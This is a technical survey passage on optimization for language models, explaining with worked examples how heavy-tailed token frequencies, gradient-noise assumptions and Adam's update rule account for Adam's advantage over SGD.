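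Predicting the next token is a classification problem with one class per token. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, argue that SGD does badly on text because it learns rare classes slowly. With two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, slow learning of the rare class would affect only 1% of the examples, but in text the rare classes together make up a large share of the data. The heavy tail is in the word frequencies, and the argument doesn't require heavy-tailed gradient noise.

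### A frequent token and a rare one

A transformer's output layer, or head, has one row of weights w_k for each token k. It multiplies this row by a vector h, which represents the text so far, to get a score for the token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities p_k. At a single position in the text, the gradient for row k is

- (p_k − 1)h if token k comes next;
- p_k h if another token comes next.

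Early in training, p_k is close to zero for nearly every token, so a row gets a large gradient only when its token comes next. If one token has a frequency of 0.5 and another 0.0005, the average gradients for their rows are about 0.5 and 0.0005 times a typical h.

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a simplified loss, ½Σπ_k w_k², where π_k is the frequency of token k and w_k is now the remaining error in its weights. Suppose one token has a frequency of 0.5, a thousand others have 0.0005 each, and all errors start at 1. The table compares gradient descent, which is SGD with exact gradients, and sign descent, which is SignSGD with exact gradients.

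| | Frequent token | Each rare token |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| First step of gradient descent, learning rate 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| First step of sign descent, learning rate 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Error after 100 steps of gradient descent | 0 | 0.90 |
| Error after 100 steps of sign descent | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |

Gradient descent fits the frequent token in one step, but after 100 steps 41% of the original loss remains, all of it from rare tokens. The learning rate can't be much higher, because the frequent token's weights become unstable at rates above 4. All gradients in this example are exact averages over the data, so they have no noise. Class imbalance is therefore an alternative to noise-based explanations of Adam's advantage.

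In this simplified loss, a token's frequency is also the curvature for its weights. In a real softmax layer with all weights at zero, every row has the same curvature, although the gradients already depend on frequency. Kunstner and colleagues show that the curvature also comes to depend on frequency as the model learns. Once the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient for row k is roughly proportional to (1 − p)π_k and the curvature to p(1 − p)π_k. At p = 0.5, both are a thousand times as large for the frequent token as for the rare one, so dividing by the size of the gradient also corrects for curvature.

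This link depends on the training path. Reversing the sign of all the weights along Adam's path produced the opposite relation.

### Rare rows as a source of noise

Word frequencies can also make gradient noise uneven. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) bounds the mean squared gradient of a rare token's row. For a token with frequency q and a batch of B tokens, the bound has a noise term proportional to q/B, a signal term proportional to q², and a term for positions where another token comes next. In magnitude, the signal therefore shrinks in proportion to q but the noise only in proportion to √q, so the rows of rarer tokens have more noise relative to signal.

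In a batch of 262,000 tokens, a token with frequency 0.0005 is the next token about 131 times, and the noise in its row of the gradient is about 9% of the signal. A token with a frequency of one in a million is the next token in only about a quarter of batches, and the noise in its row is about twice the signal. Adam still moves the rarer token's weights by an average of about 46% of the learning rate per step, according to the formula in the previous section. Under SGD, the average step for those weights is 500 times smaller than for the more common token's weights.

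Such noise can look heavy-tailed even though its variance is finite. At a single position, the gradient for a token with frequency 0.0005 is nearly always close to zero, but when that token comes next, the gradient is about 45 standard deviations from the mean. This fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion that uneven word frequencies cause the heavy tails they measured in nanoGPT.

The input embedding also has one row per token, and it has a similar problem because a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the batch. *TIDE* (2026) compares two tokens whose frequencies differ by a factor of a million and concludes that the rare token's row accumulates at most 10⁻⁵ of the squared gradient that the common token's row accumulates during training. This limit seems too low. The paper assumes a minimum gradient for the common token in each batch that contains it, and with batches of 16,384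 tokens that assumption supports a limit of only about 10⁻³, which is still a large difference.

### Experiments on text and images

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency and divided it into groups that each covered about 10% of the text. Adam reduced the loss on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the groups of rare words. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the group with the rarest words was still higher than at initialization. Validation loss showed the same pattern.

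Rare tokens might be harder to predict for reasons other than their rarity, so the researchers also created imbalance in image data, where SGD usually does well. They took 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, about 5,000 per class, and added 51,200 copies with a small barcode in one corner. Each combination of digit and barcode was a separate class, which added 10,240 classes of five images each. About half of the images were therefore in classes roughly a thousand times rarer than the original ten.

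They trained a small convolutional network on the full batch. On the original digits, both gradient descent and Adam brought the loss to zero. On the combined data, gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, while Adam made progress on both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes alone do not explain why gradient descent stalled on those images in the combined data.

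The result was similar on two subsets of ImageNet, each with roughly 10,000 images. One had 10 images from each of 1,000 classes, and the other had about 1,300/k images from the kth class. SGD and Adam trained a ResNet18 about equally well on the uniform subset, but SGD did worse than Adam on the imbalanced one. The same happened with an image transformer.

The effect also appears without a deep network. Kunstner and colleagues trained a linear softmax model on 22,528 random inputs with labels unrelated to the inputs. One class had 2,048 examples, two had 1,024 each, and so on down to 1,024 classes with two each. The model had enough parameters to memorize every label, but full-batch gradient descent was again slow on the rare classes. In a smaller version of the problem, it eventually fit them, so it was slow to learn the rare classes rather than unable to.

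Full-batch training of a one-layer transformer on a small text dataset produced the same split between frequent and rare tokens. When only the last layer of this kind of model was trained, sign descent performed about as well as Adam. Dividing the whole gradient by its length helped less, which suggests that scaling each coordinate separately matters more here than limiting the length of the whole step.

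They also changed the loss to give rare classes more weight. Weights of 1/√π_k improved SGD on all four problems they tried, from a small transformer to the linear model. Weights of 1/π_k helped on some problems but hurt on others, probably because they change the objective too much. The consistent improvement from the milder weights suggests that imbalance contributes to SGD's difficulty.

### Theory under Zipf's law

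In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how the difficulty grows with the vocabulary size, d. They studied a linear bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, with a squared-error loss and exact gradients. They assumed that the frequencies of the current token, and of the tokens that follow it, obey Zipf's law.

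At a learning rate of 1/π_1, where π_1 is the frequency of the most common token, each step of gradient descent multiplies the errors for the kth most frequent token by 1 − 1/k. The result for large d then follows:

- The loss is quadratic, so after t steps token k still has (1 − 1/k)^(2t) of its original loss.
- Gradient descent has therefore learned most tokens of rank well below 2t and barely started on those well above it.
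- The first 2t ranks cover a share of about log(2t)/log d of the text, so the remaining share of the loss is about 1 − log(2t)/log d.
- Reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value thus takes about ½d^(1−ε) steps.

To remove nearly all of the loss, gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size, d. Sign descent needs a number proportional to √d, provided the learning rate suits the length of the run. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formulas give about 8,500 steps for gradient descent and 260 for sign descent to remove 90% of the loss. To remove 99%, they give about 22,000 and 870. Both formulas describe the limit of large vocabularies, but they came close to the results on real text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

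Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent in this model. If frequencies fell as 1/k², a few tokens would make up most of the text, and the number of steps gradient descent needs would not depend on d, while sign descent would still need √d steps. So in this model, imbalance favors sign descent only if the rare tokens make up enough of the data.

The squared-error loss treats every weight separately, which suits sign descent. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025, revised 2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, therefore kept the softmax. They simplified a one-layer transformer in stages by freezing everything except the head, then removing attention, and finally giving every token the same embedding. SignSGD beat SGD at each stage. The last model, which they call the softmax unigram model, can only learn how often each token occurs, by adjusting one score θ_k per token.

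The gradient for each score is the model's probability minus the true frequency, and for rare tokens both are tiny. In a vocabulary of 10,000, the token of rank 5,000 is twice as frequent as the last one, so their scores should differ by log 2, or about 0.69. The scores start equal, and at a learning rate of 2 the difference grows by at most 0.00002 per step. Gradient descent therefore needs at least 34,000 steps to reach the correct difference.

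Yadav and colleagues prove that for small target errors, gradient descent at a fixed learning rate needs a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size d. After T steps of sign descent, the error is at most (log d)² log T/(4T), which barely depends on d. The difference comes from the distance to the solution. No score has to move by more than about ½ log d, or 5.4 for 50,000 tokens, but the length of the whole change grows as √d. The smoothness constants don't explain the difference, since in this model the constant for sign descent is only twice the one for gradient descent.

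The proof covers sign descent but not Adam, although Adam did well in the same experiments. Existing theory for Adam gives a bound no better than the one for gradient descent on this model, so Adam's advantage there remains unexplained.

Adding noise by sampling batches removed SignSGD's advantage over SGD at small batch sizes. With a vocabulary of 10,000, SignSGD ended at a higher loss than SGD for batches of 64 and 1,024 tokens, and at a lower loss for batches of 32,768. In this model, noise therefore hides the benefit of using signs, contrary to the popular explanation that noise is the source of that benefit.

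### Gaps without rare tokens

Zhang and colleagues, who measured the gap of 0.312 on a 50-million-parameter GPT, also tested whether a gap requires class imbalance. They trained a 10-million-parameter GPT on the human genome, with each nucleotide as a token. The vocabulary consists of the four nucleotides, which occur nearly equally often, and a symbol for unknown ones. SGD's final loss was still 0.127 higher than Adam's, a difference of about 11%. The gap also appeared when they grouped the nucleotides in fours or sixes, which gave vocabularies of 257 and 4,097 tokens with Zipf-like frequencies.

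Adam also outperformed SGD on a task with no classes. A small graph transformer learned to predict a solubility measure for 250,000 molecules, and its final error was about 20% (0.026) higher with SGD than with Adam.

Rare output classes are therefore not necessary for a gap between Adam and SGD, but these tests don't rule out other kinds of imbalance. A genome can have rare sequence patterns even if its nucleotides are equally common, and drug-like molecules contain far more carbon than other heavy atoms. Milligan (2025), in *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, found that imbalanced input features in graph networks also made gradient descent fail while Adam still worked. No one has tested whether such imbalance explains the genomic and molecular gaps.

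### Rare classes without a gap

Imbalance isn't sufficient either. Kunstner and colleagues noted that in their linear model, if the input vectors are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent learns each example independently, so the frequency of its class makes no difference. They consider language models different because the vectors for different tokens tend to point in similar directions.

Zhang and colleagues found exceptions in realistic networks. They first reproduced the result for an image transformer on the imbalanced ImageNet subset, with a gap of 0.183. When they used a more modern version of the model, with a different activation function and convolutions in place of the linear input layer, and clipped the gradient norm, the gap shrank to 0.012, and SGD had the lower loss for most of the run. Because they changed the architecture and added clipping at the same time, the experiment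 can't show which mattered more.

On ImageNet21K, which has about 19,000 classes with Zipf-like frequencies, SGD beat Adam. An 18-million-parameter image transformer ended 0.851 lower with SGD at a batch size of 256, although larger batches help Adam relative to SGD. Changing only the architecture could also reverse the result. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD was ahead by 0.797 on ResNet50. After three changes to the network's normalization, activation function and convolutions, Adam was ahead by 0.720 on the same images and labels.

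### Which layers need Adam

If rare tokens cause much of Adam's advantage over SGD in language models, Adam should help most in the layers that have a separate row for each token. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 50-million-parameter GPT by training some layers with Adam and the rest with SGD.

| Layers trained with Adam | Final loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
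| Normalization | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Head | 3.780 | 69% |
| Head and normalization | 3.737 | 83% |
| Head, normalization and embedding | 3.719 | 88% |
| All | 3.683 | 100% |

The head matters most, as expected from the argument about rare tokens. The shares for single layers add up to more than 100%, so the benefits overlap. Given these results and the experiments on reweighting and on balanced and imbalanced images, class imbalance is probably a major contributor to the gap in language models, though not the only one. The remaining 12% comes from the attention and feedforward layers, which have no rows for individual tokens.

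The test doesn't isolate per-coordinate scaling, though, because the layers trained with Adam in the mixed runs also had their own learning rate and momentum. Some of the improvement could come from giving the head a different learning rate from the rest of the network, which is also possible with SGD. Training the head with SGD at a separately tuned rate would show how much of the improvement depends on treating frequent and rare tokens differently within the head.

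The head's share may also be smaller in larger models. With 50,257 tokens and vectors of length 384, the head has about 19 million weights, nearly 40% of this model's parameters. That proportion is far lower in a model with billions of parameters and a similar vocabulary.

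## What independence across iterations means, and which arguments need it

Arguments about gradient noise also rely on assumptions about how gradients at different iterations relate to each other. Papers often call these assumptions "independence", but the word covers several conditions, and one can hold exactly even when another fails. Convergence theorems for heavy-tailed noise rely on one of the weakest conditions, while the argument that Adam approximates Newton's method relies on a much stronger one.

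### Five assumptions

Let z_t = g_t − ∇f(θ_t) be the gradient noise at iteration t. Let H_t be the history just before the algorithm draws batch t, including all earlier batches and the current parameters θ_t. The assumptions are:

- Zero conditional mean: E[z_t | H_t] = 0. Whatever happened earlier, the next gradient estimate is correct on average.
- Independent noise: z_t and z_s are independent random variables for all t ≠ s.
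- Independent gradients: g_{t,i} and g_{s,j} are approximately independent for all (t, i) ≠ (s, j), where i and j are coordinates. This is what Molybog and colleagues mean by time independence.
- Stationary second moment: E[g_{t,i}²] is the same at every iteration t.
- Independent denominator: v_{t,i} is independent of g_{t,i}.

Noise can have zero conditional mean without being independent across iterations. In the earlier regression example, with losses of 0.25x² and 0.75x², the noise is 0.5x or −0.5x with equal probability. Starting from x = 1, a step of SGD with a learning rate of 0.5 moves x to 0.25 if the noise is positive and to 0.75 if it is negative. The next noise value is ±0.125 if x = 0.25 and ±0.375 if x = 0.75, so its size depends on the first noise value, but its mean is zero in both cases.

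Averaging reduces the noise if each noise term z_t has zero mean given the history H_t, even if the terms aren't independent. If s < t, then z_s is part of H_t, so E[z_s z_t] = E[z_s E[z_t | H_t]] = 0. The variance of a sum of noise terms is therefore the sum of their variances, just as for independent terms. When the variance is infinite, Pang uses a version of the von Bahr–Esseen inequality that requires zero conditional mean instead of independence.

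The condition of independent gradients is much stronger, because it applies to whole gradient estimates and also rules out dependence between coordinates at the same iteration. Such dependence is hard to avoid in a language model. For example, if a rare token is never the next token in the batch, all the weights in its row of the output layer have small gradients together.

Kingma and Ba derive Adam's bias correction by assuming that the gradient's second moment is stationary. The mean of v_t is a weighted sum of the mean squared gradients so far, with weights that add up to 1 − β2^t. If those means are all equal, dividing by 1 − β2^t recovers their common value. The derivation doesn't need independence across iterations, and it holds even if the gradient never changes.

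If the mean squared gradient changes during training, v_t estimates it with some error. Kingma and Ba suggest keeping this error small by choosing a decay rate that gives little weight to old gradients. For example, if the mean squared gradient halves every 1,400 iterations, v_t is on average about twice the current mean squared gradient with β2 = 0.999, but only about 1% too large with β2 = 0.95.

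### Fresh and reshuffled data

Sampling with replacement draws each batch from the whole dataset, regardless of which examples came earlier. Sampling without replacement, or random reshuffling, shuffles the dataset, goes through it once, and reshuffles it for the next pass, or epoch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, note that reshuffling is more common in practice and that GPT-3's training sampled data without replacement.

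In a single pass, the two methods hardly differ. If the training examples are drawn independently from some source of text, each batch is a fresh sample, and the noise has zero conditional mean relative to the expected loss. Oowada and Iiduka derive this zero-mean property from smoothness and bounds on the gradient and noise, so it isn't an extra restriction in their setting. Consecutive batches cut from the same long document would violate the property.

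From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on the examples it sees, so their gradients are no longer unbiased estimates of the gradient on new text. The relevant loss is then the average over the dataset. The gradient noise for that loss has zero conditional mean when examples are sampled with replacement, the case Oowada and Iiduka analyse for fixed datasets, but not when the dataset is reshuffled each epoch.

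Suppose an epoch has four batches, and at fixed parameters their gradients in one coordinate are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the noise values are 3, −1, −1 and −1. If the batch with gradient 4 comes first, the noise in the other three must be −1. With K batches per epoch, the noise in any two batches has correlation −1/(K − 1), which is −1/3 here and about −0.001 for a thousand batches.

This violation helps SGD, because the noise cancels over the epoch if the parameters barely move. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), the error after T steps is proportional to 1/T when sampling with replacement and to n/T² with reshuffling, where n is the number of examples and each step uses one. After ten epochs, T is 10n, so the second expression is a tenth of the first.

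Convergence proofs for Adam can also work without independent batches. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove convergence, at least to a neighborhood of the points where the gradient is zero, both for sampling with replacement and for reshuffling, if β1 < √β2 and β2 is close enough to 1. Their sufficient condition on β2 is very strict. With K batches per epoch, 1 − β2 must be at most of order K⁻⁵ with replacement and K⁻⁵·⁵ with reshuffling. For K = 1,000, these bounds are about 10⁻¹⁵ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring constants. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't claim that these powers of K are the best possible.

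*From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) keeps the dataset fixed, so the only randomness comes from independent reshufflings. As β1 and β2 approach 1, a deterministic direction approximates Adam's movement over an epoch. The proof relies on independence between epochs, although batches within an epoch depend on each other.

### Slowly changing parameters and full batches

Two papers draw opposite conclusions about whether gradients are independent when parameters barely change. *AdaShift* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the loss function stays the same between iterations and concludes that gradients from independent batches are independent. Molybog and colleagues list nearly unchanged parameters, along with large batches, as a reason gradients become strongly correlated over time.

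Zhou and colleagues are right about a single coordinate, because at fixed parameters its gradient estimate is a constant plus noise from a fresh batch, and adding a constant can't create dependence.

Successive gradient estimates become dependent when the parameters move. On f = ½hx², the noise z_t shifts SGD's next position by −ηz_t and the next gradient by −ηhz_t. If the noise has the same variance at both iterations, the correlation between the two gradient estimates, given the starting position, is −ηh/√(1 + η²h²). This is about −0.01 when ηh is 0.01 and −0.71 when ηh is 1, so successive gradients are closer to independent when the parameters move more slowly.

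Full-batch training has no gradient noise, so the assumptions that the noise has zero conditional mean and is independent across iterations hold trivially. Once the starting point is fixed, every gradient is fixed too, and fixed quantities are independent in the strict sense. Molybog and colleagues can't mean this by independence, since they treat an exact gradient that never changes as a case of strong correlation.

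### A model with persistent and fresh parts

Molybog and colleagues illustrate correlation over time with a simple model. Each coordinate's gradient is the sum of a persistent part, which is ρ or −ρ and never changes, and a fresh part, which is 1 or −1 and is random at every iteration. Signs are equally likely and independent across coordinates. With β1 = 0.9 and a long memory in v_t:

- averaging leaves the persistent part of m_t at ±ρ;
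- the fresh part of m_t is roughly Gaussian, with the standard deviation of about 0.23 given earlier;
- v_t is close to the squared persistent part plus the noise variance, or 1 + ρ².

Adam's step, as a multiple of the learning rate, is therefore roughly

m_t/√v_t ≈ (±ρ + 0.23 G)/√(1 + ρ²),

where G is a standard normal variable. The table describes the distribution of this ratio across coordinates.

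| ρ | Center of each group | Standard deviation within a group | Steps with the persistent part's sign | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | Not applicable | One peak |
| 0.5 | ±0.45 | 0.21 | 98.5% | Two peaks with some overlap |
| 3 | ±0.95 | 0.07 | Nearly all | Two narrow, separate peaks |

The single peak splits in two when ρ exceeds 0.23, the standard deviation of the noise left in m_t. At ρ = 0.5, the density at zero is about 19% of its value at the peaks. At ρ = 1, it is less than 0.1% according to the formula, although Molybog and colleagues expected considerable overlap around that point. They also put the limiting peaks at about ±0.92 instead of ±1, because they take the weights in Adam's two averages to sum to β1 and β2. Under the usual update rules, the weights sum to 1.

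Momentum also affects the shape. With β1 = 0.98, the noise left in m_t has a standard deviation of only 0.10, so two peaks appear when ρ exceeds 0.10. At ρ = 0.15, the same gradients would produce one peak with β1 = 0.9 and two with β1 = 0.98.

If the noise has finite variance, ρ grows as the square root of the batch size B, because a larger batch shrinks the fresh part and leaves the persistent part unchanged. A coordinate with ρ = 0.1 at a batch size of 1,000 passes the threshold of 0.23 at a batch size of about 5,300, and reaches ρ = 0.5 at 25,000 and ρ = 3 at 900,000. If the noise shrank only as B^(−1/3), the slowest rate possible when its 1.5th moment is bounded, the same coordinate would need a batch size of 27 million to reach ρ = 3.

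Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* that mini-batch SGD approaches full-batch SGD as the learning rate goes to zero, but mini-batch Adam doesn't approach full-batch Adam. The model also helps explain this difference. SGD's average step depends only on the average gradient, while noise shortens Adam's average step. In the model, that step is 45% of the learning rate at ρ = 0.5 and 100% without noise, whatever the learning rate.

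### Persistent gradients and dependent gradients

Molybog and colleagues apply the term "correlation over time" to a persistent mean that differs between coordinates. In their model, the persistent part of each coordinate's gradient is constant, so successive gradients of that coordinate remain independent no matter how large ρ is. Successive gradients are also independent in a real network if the parameters are fixed and every batch is fresh.

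A correlation appears only when we treat the coordinate itself as random. For a randomly chosen coordinate, the persistent part has the same unknown sign at both iterations, and the correlation between the two gradients is ρ²/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.9 at ρ = 3. Similarly, across many cities, today's temperature predicts tomorrow's because some cities are always warmer, even if each city's daily deviations from its own average are independent.

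ρ is in effect a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the mean gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Kingma and Ba loosely call m̂_t/√v̂_t the signal-to-noise ratio and take a value near zero to mean that the gradient's direction is uncertain. By that reading, two separate peaks mean that the sign of the gradient is clear in almost every coordinate. This is usually desirable, but Molybog and colleagues link the two-peaked pattern to loss spikes in very large models.

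*AdaShift* illustrates the difference with a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. After the network converged, the correlation between a coordinate's gradients one to five iterations apart, averaged over coordinates, was between −0.0004 and −0.0016, so there was almost no linear dependence over time. With around 900 batches per epoch, reshuffling alone would produce correlations of about this size.

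But this correlation coefficient subtracts each coordinate's average over time, which removes the persistent part. In the model of Molybog and colleagues, the coefficient would be zero for every ρ, so the MNIST result is compatible with one peak or two.

### A problem on which Adam moves the wrong way

Independent batches and gradient noise with zero conditional mean don't guarantee that Adam reaches a minimum. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives the standard counterexample. A single parameter x stays between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern C, −1, −1, with C above 2. The slopes in each cycle add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best choice is x = −1.

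They set β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3, β2 is 0.1, and once v_t has settled into a repeating pattern, Adam moves as follows, away from the boundaries and at a constant learning rate:

| Gradient | √v_t | Change in x, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68 |

Each cycle, SGD moves x by −1 times the learning rate, which is the right direction. Adam ends up at x = 1, the worst point in the range. The large gradient contains the useful information, but it also raises the denominator of Adam's update in the same step.

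A β2 of 0.1 is far below the usual values, but Reddi and colleagues also prove that a failing example exists for every constant β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, which includes the settings common for language models. They extend the result to slopes chosen independently at random.

Their remedy, AMSGrad, replaces v_t with its highest value so far. The denominator then never shrinks, so a small gradient that follows a large one no longer gets a bigger step.

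*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removes the restriction on β1 and β2. Its example uses the slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with a small δ that depends on Adam's settings, so the gradients never exceed 3 in size. Adam again ends at the wrong boundary, as do AdamW and Muon in their versions of the example. Adam still fails when each slope is drawn independently, taking the value 2 + δ with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3.

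### AdaShift and the correlation with the denominator

Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the dependence between g_t and v_t. They add up the weight that each gradient receives over all later steps and call the total its net update factor:

k(g_t) = Σ_{i≥t} (η_i/√v_i)(1 − β1)β1^(i−t)

Here η_i is the learning rate at iteration i. For SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate, the factor is the same for every gradient. In Adam, a large gradient raises v_t and all later v_i, which lowers that gradient's factor.

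They demonstrate this with a random version of the counterexample, in which the gradient is 101 with probability 0.01 and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is 0.02, so the parameter should decrease, but Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999 increased it.

The mean squared gradient is about 103, and a gradient of 101 raises v_t by about 10%, which makes the step taken with that gradient about 5% shorter. The large gradients contribute 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 to the average and the small ones contribute 0.99 in the opposite direction, so the correct direction has an advantage of only 2%, which the shorter steps more than cancel.

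More generally, for β1 = 0, a β2 near 1 and a mean gradient μ much smaller than the noise, expanding 1/√v_t to first order gives an average step proportional to

μ − (1 − β2)κ/(2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and κ the mean of its cube. In the example, the second term is about 0.05, larger than the mean gradient of 0.02. It vanishes for symmetric noise, whose mean cube is zero. This fits a theorem that Heilman and Mohanty report from earlier work, according to which Adam converges to the true minimum of certain random quadratic problems if and only if the data distribution is symmetric.

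The approximation also suggests that the bias is usually small. In the example, the bias is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 10. With the independent slopes of Heilman and Mohanty and β2 = 0.999, Adam would move in the wrong direction only if δ were below about 0.0015. Averaging over B independent examples divides κ by B² and σ² by B, so the bias shrinks as 1/B.

Zhang, Li and colleagues defend Adam on related grounds. The counterexamples fix β1 and β2 first and then use a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas people usually start with a problem and tune the settings for it. For a fixed problem, their theorem guarantees that Adam converges to near points of zero gradient once β2 is large enough, and the remaining error shrinks as β2 approaches 1.

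The remedy in *AdaShift* is to calculate v_t from older gradients:

v_t = β2 v_{t−1} + (1 − β2) g_{t−n}²

The average m_t uses only the latest n gradients, so no gradient appears in both averages at once. Zhou and colleagues prove that every gradient has the same expected net update factor if β1 = 0, the learning rate is constant, and v_t has a fixed distribution independent of g_t. Adam's average movement is then proportional to the average gradient, as with SGD.

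The delay works only if gradients n iterations apart are independent. In the repeating pattern C, −1, −1, a delay of three iterations changes nothing, because g_{t−3} equals g_t. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails for fixed sequences. They tested the method only on the random version, where it moved the parameter in the right direction.

In 2018 experiments on image networks, AdaShift performed about as well as Adam or slightly better. The experiments didn't include transformers. Most of them also used the largest squared gradient in each block of parameters as the denominator for the whole block, instead of scaling each coordinate separately, so the results don't isolate the effect of the delay.

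On MNIST, the measured average correlation between g_t² and v_t in Adam was 0.436. Some correlation is inevitable, since v_t contains g_t². If squared gradients are independent over time with the same variance, the correlation equals √(1 − β2²), which is 0.436 for β2 = 0.9, 0.31 for β2 = 0.95 and 0.045 for β2 = 0.999.

Molybog and colleagues reject the argument that large gradients receive small steps. They observed that the distribution of Adam's updates kept the same shape at different gradient scales, as long as the gradients were much larger than ε. This observation doesn't contradict *AdaShift*. The overall scale of a coordinate's gradients cancels out of Adam's steps, but a single gradient 100 times larger than the others still receives less weight than they do.

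The two papers also address different failures. Molybog and colleagues distinguish the sudden spikes they wanted to explain from the slow drift in the counterexample of Reddi and colleagues. The bias behind the drift shrinks as batches grow, whereas ρ increases, so the drift should be worst with small batches and the spikes with large ones.

### What each argument requires

Current convergence proofs typically require independent batches or noise with zero conditional mean, but not independent gradients. Pang's theorem for heavy-tailed noise assumes that, given the history, the noise has zero mean and a bounded p-th moment. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes independent random draws, noise with zero conditional mean, and a bound on the mean squared gradient that may grow with the loss and the true gradient.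 The theorem on learning-rate schedules in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) requires only the correct conditional mean and a bounded second moment for the noise.

| Argument | Assumption about the gradients |
|---|---|
| Momentum averages out noise | Zero conditional mean and a bounded moment |
| Adam, SignSGD or clipped SGD converges under heavy-tailed noise | Zero conditional mean and a bounded p-th moment |
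| Bias correction gives v_t the right mean | Stationary second moment |
| √v_t reflects both the gradient and its noise scale | Roughly stationary second moment, and enough averaging for v_t to settle |
| Every gradient has equal influence on Adam's path | Independent denominator |
| SGD learns rare tokens slowly even with exact gradients | None |
| Adam approximates Newton's method | Independent gradients, plus conditions on the loss |

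Molybog and colleagues introduce independent gradients as one scenario in which recent parameter values would scatter equally in all directions, as the Newton argument requires. They later call independence necessary, but their model suggests that the argument needs a small ρ rather than independence.

If ρ is zero in every coordinate, Adam's steps are random and equally large in all of them, so the parameters scatter equally. A nonzero ρ adds a steady drift in the direction opposite to the persistent part of the gradient, and over k iterations this drift is about ρ√k times as large as the random scatter. v_t averages over roughly 20 iterations with β2 = 0.95 and roughly 1,000 with β2 = 0.999. For the drift to stay smaller than the scatter over that span, ρ must be below about 0.22 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. Fresh batches alone can't ensure this, because they leave the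 mean gradient unchanged.

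## Adam as an approximation to Newton's method, and the loss spikes of very large models

Newton's method uses curvature to choose both the direction and the length of a step. Around the current parameters θ, it approximates the loss by a quadratic,

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, and moves to the point where the quadratic has zero slope, δ = −H⁻¹∇f. If the loss is exactly quadratic with positive curvature, one step reaches the minimum, however uneven the curvatures are. But H has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million parameters, which is far too many to store.

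If Adam's √v_t approximated the diagonal of H, Adam would get much of the benefit of Newton's method by keeping only a running average. Molybog and colleagues at Meta proposed this in 2023 to explain Adam's success. They also argued that sudden jumps in the loss of very large models occur when one of the explanation's premises, time independence, fails.

### The derivation

Let θ* be a point where the gradient is zero, and let Δ = θ − θ* be the distance from it in each coordinate. The argument runs as follows:

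1. Close to θ*, a Taylor expansion gives ∇f(θ) ≈ HΔ.
2. The products of all pairs of gradient entries therefore form the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ ≈ HΔΔᵀH.
3. Suppose the parameters of recent iterations are scattered around θ* equally in all directions, with variance s² in each coordinate. The average of ΔΔᵀ is then s² times the identity matrix, and the average of ∇f∇fᵀ is s²H².
4. Adam's v_t averages squared gradient entries over recent iterations, so it approximates the diagonal of s²H².
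5. If H is nearly diagonal, with curvature h_i in coordinate i, this diagonal is about s²h_i², and √v_t is about s|h_i|.
6. If m_t is close to the current gradient, H has barely changed over these iterations, and √v_t is much larger than ε, Adam's step is about −(η/s) ∇_i f/|h_i|.

Apart from the factor η/s, that is Newton's step for a diagonal Hessian with positive curvatures. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 and s = 0.01, then √v_t is 1 and 0.01, and Adam's effective learning rate is 100 times as large in the flatter direction. The equal scatter relies on time independence, since independent updates of similar size spread the parameters evenly.

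Molybog and colleagues omit the absolute value around h_i, but it matters where the curvature is negative. There, Newton's method moves uphill, towards a maximum, while Adam still moves downhill. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found plenty of negative curvature in a language model with 150 million parameters. After Adam's scaling, the largest negative curvatures were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 sequences, and much larger at 1,024.

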